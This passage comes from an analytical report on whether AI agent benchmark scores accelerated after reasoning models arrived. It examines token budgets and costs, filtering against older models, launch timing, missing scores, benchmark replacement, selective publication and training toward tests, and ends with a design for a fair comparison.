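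| GPT-5.6 Sol (team of four) | 90.4% | 92.2% | 0.2 |

These gains equal one to five months of progress at the usual rate, so a chart that mixed single agents with teams would be somewhat misleading.

Running a single agent can also be expensive. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.8% as a single agent with up to 10 million tokens per question. At Anthropic's list price of $5 per million input tokens, a question that used all 10 million would cost at least $50 before any discount for repeated text.

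In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83.7% on BrowseComp with the same 10-million-token limit and price per token as Opus 5, which scored 90.8% in July. That is a rise of about 1.4 log-odds units a year, almost the same as the overall rate on BrowseComp. The two models may have used different numbers of tokens, and Anthropic may have improved the scaffold in between, but this is fairly good evidence that higher token limits did not drive progress in 2026.

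Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, scored 3 points higher than Opus 4.6, which used 4.9 times as many tokens. Mythos Preview's tokens cost five times as much, so the two models cost about the same per question. It was therefore much more efficient in tokens but only slightly more accurate for the same money. Price is the better measure for a customer, but it includes the developer's profit margin, and neither price nor token count measures how much computation Anthropic's hardware did.

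### Steps, minutes and dollars on the desktop

*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed Agent S2, an open-source desktop agent, running on GPT-4.1 as it attempted 37 OSWorld tasks. Calls to the model for planning and for reviewing the last action took 75% to 94% of the time, while clicking, typing and taking screenshots took very little. Later steps could take three times as long as early ones, because the agent sent the model its whole history each time.

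Raising the step limit can increase the cost of a run faster than the number of steps, because the model rereads its history at every step. If each step adds one screen to the history, the model reads 120 screens in total over a 15-step run (1 + 2 + … + 15) and 5,050 over a 100-step run, about 42 times as many for less than seven times the steps. Discounts for repeated text lower the cost, and some agents reduce the reading by dropping old screenshots.

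Many of the steps agents took were unnecessary. Abhyankar and colleagues wrote out a human sequence of actions for each of the 369 OSWorld tasks and compared 16 agents with these sequences. Even the leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as they needed. The best one completed 42.5% of tasks but scored 17.4% on the strictest measure of efficiency. One agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which the researchers estimate should take a person under 30 seconds.

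By September 2026, desktop agents were much faster. Aggarwal and colleagues tested 56 combinations of model, scaffold and reasoning effort on 50 representative OSWorld tasks, all on identical virtual machines. GPT-6 Astra at low effort scored 90.8% and took 90 seconds per task. Gemini 3.8 Flash matched Astra's best score of 91.6% at $0.11 per task, compared with $0.71 for Astra. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 61.8% for about a cent per task, slightly above the single-model record of 61.4% that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had set a year earlier. Luna's score includes partial credit, so the comparison makes it look slightly better than it is.

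Reasoning longer before each step sometimes shortened the whole task. When Gemini 3 Flash Preview's reasoning effort rose from low to medium, its score rose from 33.6% to 57.6% and its average time fell from 492 to 268 seconds. At low effort, it kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter text in a spreadsheet with key combinations, and used 56 steps instead of about 33.

The gain from extra computation depended on the benchmark. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% on OSWorld at both low and medium effort, though medium took twice as long and cost about twice as much. On the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, moving from low to medium effort raised its score from 35.3% to 59.9%, while high effort added only 0.2 points more and cost 72% more than medium. The original OSWorld is now easy enough that extra computation adds almost nothing, so recent differences between models are unlikely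 to come from their computation budgets on that benchmark, but easily could on OSWorld 2.0.

OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 in about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. The times come from OpenAI's own latency simulations. Astra may not be cheaper, though, because its tokens cost two and a half times as much as Sol's at Sol's current promotional price. If token use fell in proportion to time, each task would cost about a third more with Astra.

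### Falling prices and more expensive flagships

The price of reaching a given score has dropped very quickly. This table uses Steel.dev's listed prices per million tokens, assuming three input tokens for every output token.

| BrowseComp score | Model | Date of score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77.9% | GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | $57.75 |
| 77.3% | GPT-5.3-Codex | March 2026 | $4.81 |
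| 79.3% | GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | $2.15 |
| 90.1% | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | $67.50 |
| 90.4% | GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | $8.00 |
| 91.2% | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | $6.00 |

The price per token for a score of about 78% fell 27-fold in four months, and the price for about 90% fell 11-fold in three. These are extreme cases because both comparisons start with a "Pro" model, which OpenAI sells at a large premium. A model with a low price per token can still be expensive to run if it uses many tokens. AREX-2, the 27-billion-parameter model that scored 84.0%, could take up to 1,500 turns on a question.

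The best models have meanwhile become more expensive. In August 2025, GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. GPT-5.4 cost $2.50 and $15 in March 2026, GPT-5.5 cost $5 and $30 in April, and Astra launched in September at $10 and $50. A chart of OpenAI's best scores over those 13 months therefore shows models whose price per token rose eightfold for input and fivefold for output. A customer with a fixed budget would have seen slower progress in the best scores they could buy, but could also have matched the previous year's best scores for much less.

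Another measure is the cost per completed task, which is the total cost of all attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number of successes. These figures are derived from the Princeton results on tau-bench's 50 airline tasks.

| Model | Tasks completed | Total cost | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, high setting | 14 | $0.31 | $0.02 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 22 | $5.43 | $0.25 |
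| o4-mini, high effort | 28 | $11.36 | $0.41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 | $8.18 | $0.45 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 18 | $13.30 | $0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 27 | $180.49 | $6.68 |

o4-mini completed ten more tasks than GPT-4.1 at a slightly lower price for each. It cost more overall, but it also did more, and a company paying for solved cases would see a clear improvement. The measure favours weak, cheap agents, though. Gemini's two cents leave out the cost of the 36 customers it failed. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of these tasks, and by this measure it would be unbeatable.

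Newer, more expensive models do not always score higher. In October 2026, Browser Use's *Best model for browser agents* (2026) reported results on 180 live-website tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol scored 81.3 out of 100 at $1.92 a task and GPT-6 Astra scored 77.9 at $10.77. Browser Use sells a competing model, which it ran in a different scaffold and lists at 11 cents a task. It therefore has an interest in making the large laboratories' models look expensive, but that interest does not obviously favour one OpenAI model over another.

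### Does the acceleration survive at a fixed cost?

Tau-bench shows the clearest acceleration. Its best airline score rose from 36% in June 2024 to 56% on the leaderboard by April 2025, and the 56% run cost $11.36. With a limit of $8, the best single model would have been DeepSeek V3 at 44%, which is about 40% of the gain in log-odds, while a limit of $12 would leave the whole gain intact. Nobody recorded the cost of the 2024 run on a comparable basis, so either limit could be the right one. The gap between 44% and 56% is also only six tasks.

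On desktop tasks, a step limit is a rough substitute for a compute budget. In XLANG Lab's tests of Claude models in 2025, progress was about two-thirds as fast with a limit of 15 steps as with 100. This suggests most of the improvement did not come just from longer runs, but the comparison covers only the period after the break.

Correcting for computation could make an acceleration look larger, because developers could also use more computation per task without reasoning models. Agent Workflow Memory, which ran on GPT-4, used extra model calls to judge its own attempts on WebArena. If much of WebArena's early progress came from extra computation like this, correcting for it would lower the estimated rate of progress before September 2024 and make later progress look faster by comparison.

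Researchers could answer much of this question by running GPT-4o and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet with today's budgets, parallel attempts and answer checking, while those models remain available. Most of these comparisons lack scores for older models run under such conditions.

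## How do the choice, timing and replacement of benchmarks affect the comparison?

Researchers decide which questions to keep in a benchmark, when to publish it and when to replace it, and each decision can make agents seem to improve faster or slower than they did. Timing is a particular concern for Tau-bench, which shows the clearest acceleration after September 2024 but came out only three months earlier. The faster progress may partly reflect developers' attention to a new test. WebArena is older, so the same kind of attention may have sped up progress before September 2024 and hidden a later acceleration.

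### Questions that older models failed

Benchmark makers often make a test hard by discarding questions that current models can answer. InfoQ reports that BrowseComp's trainers did this using GPT-4o, o1 and an early version of deep research. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar filter, which rejected any question that leading models answered correctly.

Suppose a benchmark's makers test a model once on each of 100 candidate questions and keep only those it gets wrong. The model has a 50% chance of answering each of 50 questions correctly and no chance on the other 50, so its true score is 25%. If it gets 25 right, the makers keep the other 75, on which it has scored 0. But it still has a 50% chance on each of 25 of those, so on a second run it would average 12.5 out of 75, or 16.7%. A chart that started at 0 would show a gain of almost 17 points even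 though the model had not changed.

Running the model again removes only part of the bias, because 16.7% is still below 25%. If $p$ is the model's chance of success on each question, with mean $\bar p$ across all the candidates, its expected score after one round of filtering is

$$\bar p - \frac{\text{Var}(p)}{1-\bar p}$$

The score falls most when the model is reliable on some questions and hopeless on others.

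A second model that is equally good overall, but whose strengths are unrelated to the first model's, would still score 25% on the remaining questions. It would look better by 8 points, or 0.5 log-odds units, which is about four months of progress at BrowseComp's usual rate. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found this kind of unfairness in tests of language understanding. Filtering with a stronger model lowered every model's score, and no model rose in the rankings when the filter used the same pretrained model as it did.

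Filtering therefore exaggerates the improvement from the models used as filters to later ones. Luck may also explain some of deep research's 51.5% on BrowseComp, since an early version of deep research had failed the benchmark's questions. But filtering never raises a model's expected score, so luck could explain the whole 51.5% only if the early version could already answer more than half of the questions the trainers wrote before filtering.

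Comparing filtered and unfiltered questions of the same kind is one way to check for this bias. TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, has both because its makers filtered one part with a version of GPT-3 and then wrote a second part without a filter. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) reports that GPT-3 models do significantly better on the unfiltered part. The GPT-3 version used as the filter is no longer available, so nobody can create new questions in exactly the same way.

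The bias mainly affects web research. OSWorld's tasks came mostly from forums, tutorials and its makers' own work, and WebArena's came from templates.

### Tests published just before scores rise

Test designers try to leave room for scores to rise. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that leading models score between 0.1% and 10% when a benchmark launches. It also describes a stricter rule from Ofir Press, who created the software benchmark SWE-bench. Under that rule, questions should be so hard that models would still score zero if they became three times as good.

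When a test launches with scores this low, they are near the bottom of the S-shaped curve, where steady progress in log-odds looks like an acceleration in percentage points.

Converting scores to log-odds corrects for the shape of the curve, but not for the choice of which skills to test. METR says it is plausible that people choose benchmark topics where progress is likely in the months after publication. If so, its comparison of nine benchmarks would include only the faster-moving fields.

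This bias makes progress look faster soon after a benchmark's launch. It would therefore exaggerate the "after" rate for a benchmark launched in 2025, such as BrowseComp, and the "before" rate for WebArena, which launched in July 2023.

Researchers can test for this by comparing benchmarks at the same age instead of on the same date. The table does so with the records from the earlier sections, counting only single models for OSWorld and single agents for BrowseComp.

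| Benchmark | Launch | Best score at launch | Best score a year later | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | July 2023 | 14.4% | 33.5% | 19 | 1.1 |
| OSWorld | April 2024 | 12.2% | 32.6% | 20 | 1.2 |
| tau-bench, retail | June 2024 | 61.2% | 81.2% | 20 | 1.0 |
| tau-bench, airline | June 2024 | 35.2% | 57.0% | 22 | 0.9 |
| BrowseComp | April 2025 | 51.5% | 89.3% | 38 | 2.1 |

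WebArena's first year ended before o1-preview came out, while the first years of OSWorld and tau-bench included its release. First-year gains on the three benchmarks were nearly the same, which suggests that a benchmark's age explains a good part of how fast its scores rise. BrowseComp scores rose about twice as fast in its first year, which came entirely after o1-preview's release. This fits an acceleration, but BrowseComp is only one benchmark, its discrimination (how much scores rise for a given gain in capability) may be higher, and filtering probably lowered its starting score.

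The launch date also weakens the tau-bench result. All its scores from before September 2024 belong to models released before the test or in the same month, while the later scores come from models whose developers could have used tau-bench as a target. Because the test and the first reasoning models arrived three months apart, the effect of new training methods cannot be separated from the effect of having a new test. WebArena, which had been public for fourteen months before o1-preview, shows no clear acceleration.

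### Missing scores from older models

Many benchmarks have almost no history of results. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reproduces a 2022 count by Ott and colleagues of 3,765 benchmarks with at least one published result. Only 51% of them had results from three or more dates.

Missing models can exaggerate or hide an acceleration in benchmark scores. Suppose a benchmark's record was 10% in September 2023 and 50% in September 2025. If the best model of September 2024 would have scored 30%, but the only model tested at the time scored 20%, a steady gain of 20 points a year would look like a gain of 10 points followed by one of 30.

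| Score in September 2024 | Log-odds gained in the year before | Log-odds gained in the year after |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (best model) | 1.35 | 0.85 |
| 20% (only model tested) | 0.81 | 1.39 |

One missing score can make a slowdown look like an acceleration. If the missing score were instead for a model from September 2023, the starting score would be too low and the early rate of progress would look too high, which would hide an acceleration.

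METR found such gaps in its own data. On AIME, a mathematics competition, scores collected from public sources gave a steeper trend than Epoch AI's more complete tests, probably because the public scores lacked models from early 2024. On LiveCodeBench, the earliest score was for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model. METR thinks the larger Claude 3 Opus would plausibly have scored much higher.

Rerunning old models fills these gaps with measurements. METR did this for its time horizon by testing models released since 2019 on one set of software and research tasks. In the version used in its comparison of benchmarks, each model made eight attempts per task in METR's scaffold, with enough computation for its performance to level off. The tau-bench paper did this on a smaller scale by testing GPT-4 alongside GPT-4o, which is why that series starts in 2023.

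Rerunning old models on a test doesn't help if the test is too hard for them, because a model that scores zero might be close to solving the tasks or nowhere near it.

### When new tests replace old ones

A high score makes a test less useful for comparing models, so developers move to a harder one. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) examined 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to evaluate their models. On 27 of them, at least one company's models had reached 80%. Once a company's models scored highly on a test, the company tended to report that test less often in later announcements or drop it.

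Of the 25 benchmarks on which no model had reached 80%, 60% were from 2025 and 32% from 2024. Ten of the 25 were older than 2025, so models had passed at most 27 of the 37 benchmarks released before that year, or 73%. Deveci and Ataman's own figures therefore don't support their conclusion that models had passed nearly all of these older benchmarks. The recent dates of the unsolved benchmarks are also weak evidence of fast progress, since designers make new benchmarks hard on purpose.

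Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, used a more careful definition of saturation, based on whether a test can still separate the five best models. If the best score is $s_1$, the fifth best is $s_5$ and the test has $n$ questions, their index is

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1-s_5}{\sqrt{\left[s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)\right]/\sqrt{n}}}$$

One study collected 190 benchmarks from 61 developer documents, added widely cited ones, and kept 60 text-only tests with usable leaderboards. It gave each test an index, which is near 1 when the gap between the top models is small compared with the assumed noise. The index was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 tests and at least 0.9 for 14.

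About 43% of benchmarks under two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. When Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the benchmark properties together, however, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation.

These counts depend heavily on the formula's use of $\sqrt{n}$, where ordinary sampling error would use $n$. Akhtar and colleagues chose $\sqrt{n}$ so that very large tests would not dominate. On BrowseComp, the five best single-agent scores run from 90.1% to 91.5%, which gives an index of 0.96 (very high saturation) with $\sqrt{n}$ but 0.23 (low) with $n$. Akhtar and colleagues report that only 18% of their benchmarks stayed in the same category when $n$ replaced $\sqrt{n}$, although the order of the benchmarks stayed similar. Their study is therefore better evidence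 for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

Replacing a benchmark can make progress look slower or faster than it was. Suppose an analyst averages the best scores on three tests, which are 90%, 85% and 80%. If the analyst replaces the easiest test with a new one on which the best score is 10%, the average drops from 85% to 58%, although no model got worse. The average will then rise quickly as developers improve on the new test. OSWorld's harder successor would have this effect on any average that included it.

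Joining the two tests through a model that took both avoids the drop but can exaggerate later progress. Suppose a model scores 80% on the old test and 20% on the new one, and its successor scores 40% on the new one. The successor's gain is about 1 log-odds unit, which would match a rise from 80% to 91% on the old test if both tests had the same discrimination. If the new test has twice the discrimination, meaning that log-odds rise twice as fast with ability, the same improvement would have raised the old score only to 87%. Analysts can check for this by giving several models both tests and comparing the log-odds gaps between models on each.

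### Which scores developers publish

Developers also choose which results to announce. The makers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have not published the models' scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, or MATH-500, a mathematics test, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). Both tests are close to saturated, but a company may also leave out a score because of cost or marketing. *GardenBench* (2026) notes that outside researchers have sometimes measured lower scores than the models' developers reported.

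Companies may use different models for different benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that Meta's team did this with Llama 4 to get better results.

When developers publish results selectively, progress looks faster on popular tests and slower on neglected ones. This may explain some of WebArena's apparent slowdown, since OpenAI has no listed WebArena result after Operator. To measure this bias, an independent group would have to run the same models on both the tests developers still report and those they have dropped. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), which looked for faults in benchmarks, also relied partly on developers' choices, because it drew part of its sample from tests that appeared in at least two of five recent release reports.

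Who reports the scores can also change over time. In a collection of 64 benchmarks, *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found that developers' own scores were concentrated among the older tests it used to link the series. If developers tend to report higher scores than outsiders do, early models will look better than they were, and later progress will look slower than it was.

Dates can also distort the comparison, because researchers often test a model months after its release. Using the date of the result moves older models' abilities into the "after" period. Using the model's release date puts the result too early when the scaffold is newer. WebOperator, for example, ran GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in a 2025 scaffold. The right date is the first day on which both the model and the scaffold existed. Some leaderboards also list many variants and resubmissions, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*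 (2026) left out three such leaderboards for this reason when it estimated how often companies advance. Extra entries can distort a trend in the same way as more frequent releases.

### Training towards popular tests

Developers who know a benchmark can create similar practice tasks without copying its questions. A survey, *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024), describes two studies in which OpenAI's models did significantly better on benchmarks released before the models than on those released afterward, even after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Training on copied questions or on similar tasks could produce this result, and both exaggerate progress on well-known tests.

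Researchers can detect the effect by measuring whether newer models gain more on exposed tasks than on unexposed ones. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a test of agents that build video games, compares nine pairs of older and newer models on 84 tasks. It calculates

$$(\text{new}_A-\text{old}_A)-(\text{new}_B-\text{old}_B)$$

where group $A$ is 46 tasks from October 2025 without public solutions and group $B$ is 38 tasks from April 2026 with them. Subtracting the older model's scores removes any constant difference in difficulty between the groups. *OpenGameEval* found no clear difference, but its margin of error was wide. Both groups had also been public in some form, since the prompts and checks for group $A$ had been available for longer.

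Image recognition is a more reassuring case. The machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how researchers rebuilt the test sets of two famous benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by following the original procedures, then ran models from many years on the new images. Every model scored lower, but models that had done better on the old images still did better on the new ones, even though researchers had had more time to tune the newer models to the old tests. The progress measured over years of using the same tests was therefore at least partly real.

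That experience may not carry over to agents. The new images came from the same sources as the old ones, so the experiment couldn't show whether the models had improved at anything broader. Reinforcement learning on simulated tasks also lets developers train models on a benchmark's format far more directly. In the LiveBrowseComp study, three developers' gains on BrowseComp all shrank on new questions, and one almost disappeared.

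### What do composite indexes and reruns fix?

People who argue that progress accelerated can reply that the acceleration also appears in measures that don't depend on the history of any single test. Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks, so it can continue after one of them saturates, and METR runs old and new models on the same tasks. These methods reduce bias but don't eliminate it.

| Source of bias | Composite index | Old and new models rerun on fixed tasks |
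|---|---|---|
| Filtering against older models | Remains if the index includes filtered tests | Remains if the tasks were filtered |
| Launch timing | Corrects for the S-shaped curve, not for the choice of skills | Same |
| Missing older scores | Reduced if enough models share tests | Removed |
| Replacement of tests | Reduced, but depends on how tests are joined | Removed while the tasks leave room to improve |
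| Selective publication | Remains where developers supply the scores | Removed if the researchers publish every run |
| Training towards the test | Reduced if developers target only a few of the tests | Remains unless the tasks are hidden |

Lewis argues that the index and the time horizon may both show acceleration because of how their tests are combined, in which case their agreement is not independent confirmation that progress sped up. The index began rising faster in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning were introduced in the same period. Adding tests in the areas where reasoning models are strongest biases the index in their favour. METR's time horizon also begins rising faster at about the point where agents move from its short tasks to its longer ones.

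Lewis finds some support for this in Epoch AI's other results. WeirdML, which did not show the acceleration, is a single test with low discrimination, and the mathematics index seems to accelerate less than the broad one. He says the evidence is far from conclusive. His argument can't explain the jump on Online-Mind2Web in early 2025, because Xue and colleagues ran all those agents on the same tasks.

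Ho and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in the index. Splitting one benchmark into two similar ones would double its weight, even though the questions were the same. They also think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models have done well on them yet. That would tend to overstate the latest models' ability, since a given score on a harder test implies more ability.

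### How to make a fair comparison

A study designed to settle the question would need these features.

1. **Fixed tasks.** The tasks, websites, databases and checking programs should stay the same for every model, and researchers should not choose tasks by whether a particular model fails them. They should also run an agent that does nothing, to find tasks that need no work.
2. **Old and new models.** The study should cover the main releases since GPT-4, including ordinary models released after o1-preview. Otherwise, a model's age and its type would change together.
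3. **One scaffold.** Every model should use the same simple software. Because some models work best with the tools they trained on, a second run in each developer's own scaffold would show how much the shared one holds them back.
4. **Several budgets.** Each model should attempt the tasks at low, medium and high limits on cost and steps, so that researchers can compare whole curves instead of single scores.
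5. **Hidden questions.** Half the tasks should be unpublished but made in the same way as the public half. If newer models gain much more on the public half, developers have probably tuned them to it. Running a test through a company's service reveals the questions to that company, so all the models should take the hidden half at about the same time.

Akhtar and colleagues found that private tests saturate about as often as public ones, but only four of the 60 benchmarks they studied were private. Private questions can still reveal tuning to a benchmark, even if they don't delay saturation.

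The tasks would need to vary widely in difficulty. If the best agents gained 1 to 1.5 log-odds units a year, they have improved by roughly 3.5 to 5 units since GPT-4. Tasks of a single difficulty can measure about that much improvement as scores rise from 10% to 90%. Publishing results for each task would let researchers estimate ability with item response theory instead of relying on the overall percentage.

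The number of models matters as much as the number of tasks for detecting an acceleration. If scores scatter around the trend by 0.3 log-odds units, about eight models on each side of o1-preview, spread over 18 months or more, would be enough to detect a doubling in the rate of progress from 1 unit a year to 2. With 400 tasks, sampling error at a score of 50% would add only about 0.1 units to each result, so adding models would help more than adding tasks.

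METR's time horizon comes closest to this design, but its tasks are mostly software engineering. An equivalent for websites, desktops or customer service would have to test the oldest models first, because companies eventually withdraw them.
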